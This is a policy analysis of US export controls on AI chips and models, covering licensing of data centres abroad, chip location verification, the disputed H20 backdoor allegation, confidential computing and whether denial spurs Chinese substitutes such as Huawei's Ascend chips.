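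The likely cost to Malaysia is modest. In the worst case estimated by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, six months of disruption at data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction could lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. But data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so losing the whole business would be far worse. Uncertainty may do more damage than refused licences. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that lenders hold back when nobody can say when the chips will arrive, and he expected new projects to be delayed by months.

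### What other buyers have given, and kept

The Gulf states are giving the United States more than money in return for chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and committed to investing about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Removing Huawei equipment is probably the clearest recent concession, since a country that wanted several suppliers would have kept it.

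The investment pledge is harder to interpret. If a chip costs $40,000, the 35,000 that Washington authorised for the UAE in 2025 were worth about $1.4 billion, a thousandth of the pledge, so the UAE cannot have been paying only for those chips. It would have invested much of its oil money in the United States anyway. These investments also give each side leverage over the other, because American companies come to rely on Emirati capital and Washington could freeze it.

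The UAE still needs American permission after the bargain. Holland & Knight lists it among the destinations that need a licence under the November rule, with an exception for deals between approved companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's published summary names only the other five countries. Qatar has accepted a different kind of American control, in which American companies will run the data centres that hold most of its new chips.

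India is adopting foreign AI while developing its own as insurance. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its staff and build products on it for regulated industries. The Indian government subsidises computing power for domestic developers through its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, and has chosen the Indian company Sarvam to build a national language model. But much of that work runs on Nvidia chips, so an Indian model would protect the country much better against an order like June's than against one like November's.

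European measures have a similar gap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would put more compute under European law and make it harder for an American cloud company to cut Europe off. But European companies make no comparable AI chips, so Washington would still control the supply of new ones.

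### A Chinese reading of the exports programme

Researchers at Fudan University wrote in March 2026 that the American AI Exports Program and the licensing rules serve the same purpose. The Commerce Department had just withdrawn a draft rule that would have sorted foreign buyers by the number of chips they wanted. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light conditions, and larger projects would have needed prior approval. Above 200,000 chips, the rule would have required security assurances from the buyer's government and a matching investment in American AI from the buyer.

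That draft failed, but the Fudan researchers argue that the exports programme pursues the same goal by friendlier means. Washington need not check every sale if it can choose and supervise the sellers. The programme's packages then export American rules along with the chips. The researchers think the United States is becoming a gatekeeper that sells access on its own terms, and that host countries may end up with data centres on their territory that resemble American "enclaves".

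Some of this has held up well. The November rule reaches foreign data centres and makes chip sales depend on what those data centres reveal about their customers. The prediction of a worldwide licensing system looks overstated so far, because the same rule formally scrapped President Biden's plan for one and named only a few destinations. The researchers also say little about why a country might want an American package. A government that lacks engineers may happily accept supervision in return for a hospital system that works.

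They expect the world to split into an American camp and another that has to develop on its own. American critics share part of the worry. Khan objected that the withdrawn draft was so broad that the administration might want it for bargaining with allies, although its stated purpose was security. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that countries could instead come to rely on cheap Chinese systems that don't work with American ones.

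### What weakens the supplier's hand

Cutting off customers costs the supplier money, and its own companies will resist. After Bloomberg reported the tiered draft on 5 March, Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% and its competitor AMD's fell 2%. The government had withdrawn the draft by 13 March, though investors were only part of the reason, since White House officials also disliked it. Hirschman expected trade to create groups in the dependent country that lobby for the supplier. In AI, groups in the supplier's own country also lobby for its customers.

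The November rule avoids some of this resistance by exempting American-headquartered companies, so Microsoft or Google can take over business that a Malaysian or Singaporean operator loses. A rule that moves revenue to American companies is much easier to sustain than one that destroys it, as the June order did. But foreign operators can see their American competitors gaining from a rule that Washington justifies on security grounds.

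Some customers can also retaliate. China's threat over rare earths in 2025 led Washington to suspend its rule on subsidiaries for a year, which is the best evidence that leverage over the main rival is weak. Few other countries can retaliate as effectively. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and the European Union has had a legal instrument for retaliating against economic coercion since 2023, but using either would mean a dispute with the United States, an ally Europe relies on for defence. Malaysia tests and packages chips for American companies, but Anwar mentioned those companies' investments as something his government had to consider, so at present the investments seem to restrain Malaysia more than they protect it.

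The argument that each use of leverage drives customers away is strongest for models. A company that lost Fable 5 could switch to another American model or a Chinese open-weight one, and a company that only heard about the order could prepare to do so. Advanced chips have poor alternatives, since Huawei is struggling to supply even China. American leverage over chips could therefore last for years even if every buyer resented it, while leverage over models might wear out after a few uses. Malaysia's quick compliance in November and the European talk of sovereignty after June are consistent with this difference, but two episodes are too few to establish it.

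Advocates of selling want customers to become dependent, but whenever Washington uses that dependence as leverage, it shows the remaining customers that it could do the same to them. If Washington never uses it, it gains only sales revenue and the hope of influence.

### Tests due in early 2027

The November rule offers a fairly good test because it has a deadline. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If most of them drop those customers, and Malaysian inspectors stop the chips from being diverted, the threat will have changed behaviour. If the customers reappear behind new intermediaries, or move to countries outside the list, Washington will have gained little beyond promises. A comparison with countries that host Chinese customers but do not need the new chip licences would help separate the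 effect of the threat from a general loss of interest in renting abroad.

Rewards matter as much as penalties. If the Bureau grants licences faster to governments that cooperate, or takes one of them off the list, other countries will learn that concessions work. But if Malaysia keeps its promises and still waits months for chips, the next government that Washington pressures will have less reason to agree.

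For models, the useful evidence is in contracts. Researchers could compare what foreign banks, ministries and telecoms companies bought before and after June 2026, and whether they began to require a second supplier or a copy of the model they could run themselves. A fall in American companies' sales alone would prove little, because Chinese models were already gaining on price. If the order had an effect, sales would fall more sharply among foreign customers than among American ones, since both lost Fable 5 but the order targeted only foreigners.

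China's response will test whether the United States is willing to enforce the rule. The trade truce expires on 10 January, five weeks before the licence deadline, and Beijing has threatened unspecified countermeasures. If it restricts rare earths again and Washington suspends the rule again, the five countries will have seen the United States negotiate with China, which can retaliate, while enforcing its terms on customers that cannot.

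## Is foreign AI a surveillance channel?

The November rule makes some suppliers report to the US government on data centres abroad, and a customer may wonder what else its supplier passes on. That depends mostly on whose computers run the AI.

API providers can read what their customers send, and they examine it to catch abuse. In October 2025 OpenAI published a report on accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with plans to monitor social media. Anthropic likewise drew on its records of how customers used Claude when it accused Alibaba. Both companies had good reasons to look, but a Chinese official who reads these reports learns that American firms can tell what Chinese users are working on.

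The provider's government can also demand the data. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to comply with valid legal orders for data they control, even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent. Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. For several months in 2025, a judge in a copyright case made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect API customers whose agreements ruled out storage, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

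A cloud operator normally sees less, because its tenants run their own software. It knows how many chips a tenant uses and for how long. It also controls the machines, so it could read their memory if it wanted to or a government ordered it to. Chips in the buyer's own data centre reveal little unless something on them sends data back, and that data has to leave through the buyer's network. An open-weight model running on a computer with no internet connection can't send its maker anything.

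### How a chip can prove where it is

In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify the location of advanced chips to keep smugglers from diverting them to China. Its sponsors said the technology to do this already existed, and independent experts told Reuters much the same that month.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in t milliseconds is at most about 100t kilometres away. If it answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed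 it up. The exchange reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but not what the chip is computing.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text of the bill dated 15 July, would have required location verification before export, starting a year after the law passed. The drafters changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which seems to leave room for checks outside the chip.

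### The H20 allegation

Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator wanted the company to explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden access that could let someone track the chip or turn it off. China Daily (2025) adds that Nvidia had to submit supporting material.

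The Chinese regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the first reason as a reference to the Chip Security Act.

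Neither reason is evidence that the H20 has a tracking function or a kill switch. The experts had discussed what Nvidia could do, and a bill that would require tracking if anything weakly suggests that the chips lacked it. The regulator cited no test of an H20, and no independent engineer is known to have found either feature in one.

Nvidia denied the allegation immediately and later gave a fuller response in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that hidden controls would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip to which the American government would have held the keys and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also distinguished a kill switch from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional and controlled by the owner. The company wanted to sell chips in China and avoid an American tracking mandate, so it would have denied the allegation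 whether or not it was true. But it also had a lot to lose if a customer proved the denial false.

A Chinese customer could have tested the allegation that the H20 reports its location, because a chip that does this has to send data out. An engineer can put an H20 server behind a firewall and record what it tries to send. The alleged remote shutdown is much harder to rule out. A dormant switch might send nothing while it waits for a particular input, and it would be hard to find in a chip that has about 80 billion transistors and runs firmware that Nvidia writes and signs.

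Beijing had better grounds for its general suspicion. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they expected smugglers to divert to China. In 2014, journalists published leaked documents showing National Security Agency (NSA) staff intercepting American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planting surveillance devices in it. In both cases, someone tampered with particular shipments, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge.

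### Nvidia's optional tracker becomes compulsory

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in monitoring service, later called Fleet Intelligence, for data-centre owners. The customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the readings include power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic, errors and firmware versions. The program can't change anything on the server, and its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. Wccftech quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips have no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely.

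These readings contain no prompts or model weights, but they could still be useful to an intelligence agency. Thousands of linked chips running near full power for two months are probably training a large model, and the agency could estimate the size of the run and when it finished.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install the service, which had been optional. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system will verify the identity and location of chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security inspects them, and that Nvidia will also physically check them after delivery. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language report, stresses that the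 software is neither a built-in GPS unit nor a remote switch. That is correct, but in 2025 Nvidia defended such tools by saying that customers chose to use them, and neoclouds outside the United States no longer have that choice.

Congress may go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and a June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would require a reliable way to detect whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. By December lawmakers wanted to add the bill to the annual defence act. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says chipmakers would also have to notify the government of suspected diversion.

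The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, that of course the company could meet them. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. The bill would accept site inspections or sworn company statements as well as signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) cites a CSET finding that signals would be the cheapest of the three.

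None of these methods could turn a chip off. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

### Huawei and DeepSeek

American officials have made similar allegations about Chinese technology, arguing for more than a decade that Beijing could use Huawei's telecoms equipment to spy. They cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support intelligence work. In 2020 American officials told The Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter phone networks through interfaces built for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and Washington published no technical proof.

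Britain examined Huawei's products more closely than almost any other country. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared engineers inspected them under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The engineers also struggled to confirm that the source code Huawei showed them was the code running in British networks.

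The inspections found poor security but no proven backdoor, and could not give full assurance. In July 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials doubted they could vouch for the new parts.

DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China. In February 2025 a Canadian company, Feroot Security, found code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned operator. Experts consulted by the Associated Press confirmed that the code was there but saw no data go to China Mobile in their tests. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in the ByteDance group without the users' consent. A US House committee accused DeepSeek of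 funnelling Americans' data to the Chinese state, but no public document shows Chinese officials reading the prompts.

These findings concern DeepSeek's app and website, not the copies of its open weights that users run on their own servers. A ban on the app therefore makes more sense as a privacy measure than a ban on the weights.

### Why checks divide the two sides

A leader that shares strong AI wants to know that the recipient is not using it to build weapons or train a competing model. To check, it has to see some of what the recipient does, and the recipient fears this surveillance.

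Let m be the share of misuse that monitoring would catch, from 0 to 1. The leader gains G from sharing but expects to lose R if it catches no misuse, and proportionally less as m rises, so it offers access only if m is above 1 − G/R. The rival gains H from access but would lose S in exposed secrets under full monitoring, and proportionally less under weaker monitoring. It also expects to lose F from a possible hidden backdoor, whatever checks are agreed, so it accepts only if m is below (H − F)/S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 30, R is 100, H is 40, S is 80 and F is 0. The leader then needs m above 0.7 and the rival needs it below 0.5, so no level of monitoring is acceptable to both.

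| Situation | The leader needs m above | The rival accepts m below | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| Checks that reveal less (S = 50) | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A less dangerous product (R = 50) | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Checks that reveal less, but a suspected backdoor (S = 50, F = 30) | 0.7 | 0.2 | No |

A less dangerous product is probably also worth less to the rival. If H falls to 30, the deal in the third row disappears. In the last row, even a false allegation does damage, because F measures what the rival suspects.

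American chip sales have run into both sides of this problem. Beijing grew suspicious of the H20 while Congress was still only discussing checks. The H200s that Washington later licensed for China apparently had no checks after shipment. Nvidia's general counsel knew of none, according to John Moolenaar's account of a congressional interview in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*. Moolenaar has a reason to emphasise this because he wants tighter controls, but his reaction also shows how members of Congress can respond to unmonitored sales.

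### Partial remedies

A buyer can run a foreign model on its own machines. This is possible even with some closed models. Google, for example, sells a version of Gemini for data centres with no internet connection. Self-hosting keeps the prompts at home, but the model itself may still be untrustworthy. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 from its downloaded weights and found serious flaws in 19% of the code it wrote. The share rose to about 27% when the prompt placed the customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek intended this, but a spy agency could exploit the flaws either way. Self-hosting also prevents the leader from seeing misuse.

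**Inspection.** A government can buy chips and take apart a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips carry an implant, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 29 gives a 95% chance when one chip in ten carries an implant, and a sample of 299 gives the same chance when one in a hundred does. That is cheap for a government. But the laboratory has to recognise the implant, and if an agency tampers with only one shipment to one ministry, the sample will almost certainly miss it. Firmware updates can also change a chip's behaviour after the inspection, a problem British engineers knew well from Huawei.

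**Confidential computing** keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it, so a cloud operator can't read its tenant's prompts or weights. The tenant first needs proof that the machine is genuine. In Nvidia's version, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

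This gives real protection to a Malaysian tenant that distrusts its data-centre operator, but very little to a Chinese tenant that distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia makes the chip and also supplies the keys and the reference values. Fleet Intelligence offers the check on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips but not on the one before, which includes the H20 and the H200. The protection against operators also has gaps. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's checks.

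Nuclear arms control might offer a better design for rivals. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency specialists worked on instruments that would confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while showing the inspector only a red or green light. A chip check could likewise report only whether the chip is in the permitted region. The governments never put the nuclear instruments into use, partly because each side had to trust equipment that the other might have altered.

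### Evidence neither government has published

Beijing could largely settle whether the H20 has a tracking function by publishing recordings of what an isolated H20 server tries to send, with enough detail for a laboratory in a third country to repeat the test. It could also publish what Nvidia submitted after the summons. Chinese buyers' later decisions about the H20 are weak evidence, because the government also wanted customers for Huawei. A remote switch would be much harder to disprove. The most convincing evidence of one would probably come from inside Nvidia or an American agency, just as the proof that the NSA intercepted equipment came from inside the NSA.

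To settle the question for Huawei, Washington would have to publish what it told allies in private. For DeepSeek, the missing evidence is a record of officials obtaining users' data. American providers can't fully reassure foreigners either, because American law lets them report national security demands only in broad numerical bands. A foreign customer can't tell from these whether any of the demands concerned it.

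The Chip Security Act could provide a new test. Its June text would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a mechanism. If the department published the full design, and foreign laboratories confirmed that the mechanism sent only a chip's identity and a timed reply, Beijing would find it much harder to call the checks a backdoor. If Congress added Foster's licence check, the July 2025 accusation would be largely true of new chips.

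## Does denial produce home-grown substitutes, and would supply prevent them?

Opponents of export controls and Chinese advocates of self-reliance agree that a state that can't buy a technology will learn to make it. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from René Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, that controls force other ecosystems "to grow up". If he is right, withholding AI chips from China creates the competitor that Washington fears. But a home-made substitute may come too late or work too badly to matter, and the state may have planned to build it before anyone refused to sell.

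### Navigation satellites and a rocket engine

In a popular account, India asked the United States for Global Positioning System (GPS) data while fighting Pakistan around Kargil in the summer of 1999, Washington refused, and India decided to build its own navigation satellites. The news site ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) presents this as fact.

The evidence for the refusal is weak. Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst, wrote that no official public information supports it, only a few media references. ThePrint's version, in which India wanted GPS to reveal where Pakistani troops were, also gets the technology wrong. GPS satellites broadcast timed signals that a receiver uses to work out its own position, and they can't detect people on the ground.

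The EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India 'Ditches' US GPS* gives a more plausible version, which attributes the problem to "selective availability", an error that the American military deliberately added to the civilian signal. But that error affected civilian users everywhere, including Americans, until the United States switched it off in May 2000. India's air force did use GPS in the war and fitted it to fighters for the first time, according to Chauhan's *GPS Fixed in Fighter Aircraft for 1st Time in Kargil War*. India may have asked for the precise military signal, which the United States reserves for its own forces and selected partners, but neither government has published such a request.

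The Indian government approved its own system, now called NavIC, in 2006 and launched the first satellite in July 2013, 14 years after the war. The system works poorly, and ThePrint reports that a minister told parliament only four of its 11 satellites could provide positioning. A receiver needs four satellites to fix its position, so there was no spare. The atomic clock on one of the first-generation satellites has also stopped. India imported the clocks for that generation, so even the home-grown system relied on a foreign supplier.

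India's cryogenic rocket engine is a better case because nobody disputes the refusal. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen and can lift heavier satellites than older designs. In 1991 the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos agreed to sell India some engines and the know-how to make them. The United States said the deal broke rules against spreading missile technology, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space organisations. Moscow dropped the transfer of know-how in 1993.

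India began its own project in 1994. Its first cryogenic engine failed in flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, about 20 years after Russia backed out. The engine closely resembles the Russian one, and India has since flown a larger engine of its own. The project succeeded, but Russia had sold India seven finished engines in place of the know-how, so India could study them and keep launching satellites while it learned.

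It is doubtful that a US denial of GPS prompted China to build its BeiDou navigation system. In 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and a retired Chinese officer later claimed that some went astray because the United States had interfered with GPS. No independent evidence confirms this, and Beijing had already approved BeiDou in 1994. China joined Europe's Galileo navigation project in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive work, and China turned to building a bigger system of its own. BeiDou has covered the whole world since 2020 and is comparable to GPS for most users. Civilian GPS remained free in China throughout, so supply did not stop Beijing from building an alternative that its armed forces could trust.

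### Huawei after 2019

In May 2019 Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and Google could no longer supply its services for new Huawei phones. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) write in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, that this led Huawei to develop its own operating system. But the company unveiled HarmonyOS three months later, so its engineers must have started before the listing. Huawei took about two years to put the system on phones and five to drop compatibility with Android. HarmonyOS is a good substitute in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, and a much weaker one abroad.

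Losing chips hurt Huawei far more. In 2020 the US government barred foreign factories that use American tools from making chips for Huawei without a licence. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, had recently become one of the world's ten largest chip sellers and relied on TSMC to make its best products. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021.

In August 2023, three years after the cut-off, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. Beijing saw such phones as early evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, according to CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, while American officials saw them as evidence that the controls were working. Both were partly right, because SMIC had learned to make a chip that many outsiders thought it couldn't make, but its process was a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei's phones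 in 2020.

Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018, before either restriction, and its CANN software dates from the same year, so the controls did not create this rival, though they did push Chinese developers towards it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much stronger ones. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The newest Ascend, the 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

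Many Ascend chips also contain foreign parts. An engineering teardown found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in the 910C. Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a chip), according to an estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2026 production shows that memory is still a problem:

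| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only 16% of the year's chips will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories, and about a third will rely on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to replace. The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. Using Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, little more than in 2026 and roughly 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output. It could exceed that by using smuggled memory or putting slower memory in more of its chips.

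Making the processors is also slow. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei Ascend processor, while TSMC takes around three months for similar chips, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Cambricon, the other big Chinese AI chip designer, has a worse problem, since four out of five of its chips miss their target specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

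Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many weak chips. Its newest system links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Congestion may delay messages between distant chips, however, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the system handles it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in networking, but doubts that this closes the gap.

The controls probably help Huawei most with software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. But developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to keep trying, and Huawei learns what to fix from each failure. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way, by working with demanding customers.

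Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, only 12–18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. That would still be at least ten times all the compute China probably has now. Huawei can therefore supply much of what Beijing wants at home even if it fails to compete with Nvidia abroad.

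### The rivals that never appeared

Jet engines are weaker evidence that refusing to share technology produces rivals than the examples people tend to cite, such as India's rocket engine or Europe's Ariane rocket, which followed American conditions on launching the Symphonie satellite. China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s, and Western governments stopped selling it arms after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. China relied on Russian engines for decades, and its newest fighters switched to Chinese ones only around 2020. India began developing its Kaveri fighter engine in 1989, but it never powered the aircraft it was designed for.

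| Technology | What suppliers withheld | Time to a working substitute | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian satellite navigation | Perhaps the precise GPS signal, 1999 | 14 years to the first satellite | Poor |
| Indian rocket engine | Russian know-how, 1993 | About 20 years | Close to the Russian engine |
| BeiDou | Nothing certain | 26 years from approval to global service | Comparable to GPS |
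| Huawei's operating system | Google's services, 2019 | Two years, or five without Android | Good in China, weak abroad |
| Huawei's phone chips | TSMC's factories, 2020 | Three years | A generation behind the chips it lost |
| Chinese fighter engines | Western engines and know-how, 1989 | About 30 years | Good enough for its newest fighters |
| Advanced lithography | ASML's best machines, 2019 | None yet | A prototype |

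Huawei replaced Google's software fastest because programmers could study Android's public code and copy what they needed. Jet engines and chipmaking machines depend on manufacturing skills that companies learn over many years and don't fully write down. A rival can own a finished turbine blade and still not know how to cast one that survives the heat. AI chips need both software and advanced manufacturing, so Huawei may close the software gap long before SMIC closes the manufacturing gap.

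People remember successful substitutes more than failed ones, so they badly overestimate how often denial produces good substitutes. In an invented example, suppliers refuse to sell 50 technologies and their targets build good substitutes for ten. If people remember eight of the ten successes but only four of the 40 failures, because failures give them little to celebrate, two-thirds of the cases they remember are successes, though the real rate is one in five. Advocates of withholding can underestimate the rate by citing only lithography.

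Access to foreign lithography machines may explain some of China's long delay in building its own. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, founded in 2002, spent two decades trying to build competitive machines, but its best proven one was suited to the kind of chips Intel was making in about 2004. For most of that time, Chinese factories had little reason to buy the company's machines because they could buy better ones from ASML. The Dutch government began withholding ASML's most advanced type in 2019 and restricted others only later.

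### What studies of Chinese companies find

Economists have tried to measure the effect of denial by comparing companies that lost access to American technology with similar ones that did not. Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18, so economists could compare companies that had imported products in the remaining 59 categories with companies that had imported only products in the 18 removed.

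The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and other countries' suppliers did not fill the gap. By 2013 the companies had increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers' patents on related technology more than quadrupled, but this was an increase of only about 0.07 patents a year for each supplier, or one every 14 years. The rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched the two groups more closely.

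Cao and colleagues found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, whose patent applications fell by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The 2007 rule took away particular products, while the Entity List seems to have disrupted relationships as well, which may explain part of the difference.

Yet both studies found more patenting further up the supply chain. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese companies in fields that supply technology to the restricted fields patented modestly more. Huawei's experience looks similar, since the 2020 cut-off damaged its chip business and gave SMIC a large customer that could no longer buy from TSMC. Denying a company technology may hurt it while strengthening its domestic suppliers.

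But patents are a poor measure of technology. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) points out that they also reflect government incentives and companies' export plans. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), a study of listed Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023, found that companies under American controls applied for more patents but that patent quality fell, mainly in state-owned companies and in fields that Beijing's industrial policy did not favour. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Chinese patents in general have become narrower and less innovative.

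Denial can also reduce the flow of foreign ideas. According to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less there.

A surge in innovation may not end dependence. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's cuts to rare earth exports in 2010 led companies around the world to develop new technology and other sources. Yet Beijing's rare earth threat still worked against Washington in 2025.

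### Would steady supply have prevented it?

China's drive to replace foreign technology, including its 2014 chip fund, began long before the chip controls of October 2022. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers. Papers from China accounted for 1% of the matches in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, the year before the controls.

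A phrase that appears in both a patent and a Chinese paper doesn't prove that the inventor learned the idea from the paper, and American researchers were still the first to use 41% of the older phrases. China leads in the science behind its semiconductor patents but still lacks TSMC's manufacturing skill. Even so, China's long rise in that science is hard to attribute to controls that came near its end.

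Ordinary chips are stronger evidence that China would have built substitutes anyway. American controls mostly left these older designs alone, yet Chinese capacity to make them grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. China now has about half the world's capacity for these chips. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers use domestic chips partly as a hedge against future controls, but government pressure and better Chinese products also contributed.

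Supply can even help a rival develop its own technology. Huawei learned to design excellent phone chips while TSMC was willing to make them. China bought high-speed trains from Japanese and European companies in the 2000s, along with some of the know-how, and soon built its own. By contrast, Western companies sold China finished airliner engines but kept the know-how, and China was still testing its own alternative in the mid-2020s. Whether a buyer develops a substitute seems to depend more on what the supplier sells than on whether it sells at all.

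Suppose a Chinese company must spend 60 to develop a competitive AI chip, and would earn 50 over the chip's life if no foreign chips were available. The government has to contribute 10. If foreign chips take 80% of the market, the company earns only 10 and the government must contribute 50. Foreign supply therefore makes self-reliance five times as expensive for the government, but doesn't prevent it if the government is willing to pay. If years of working with foreign technology have cut the development cost to 40, the government's contribution falls from 50 to 30.

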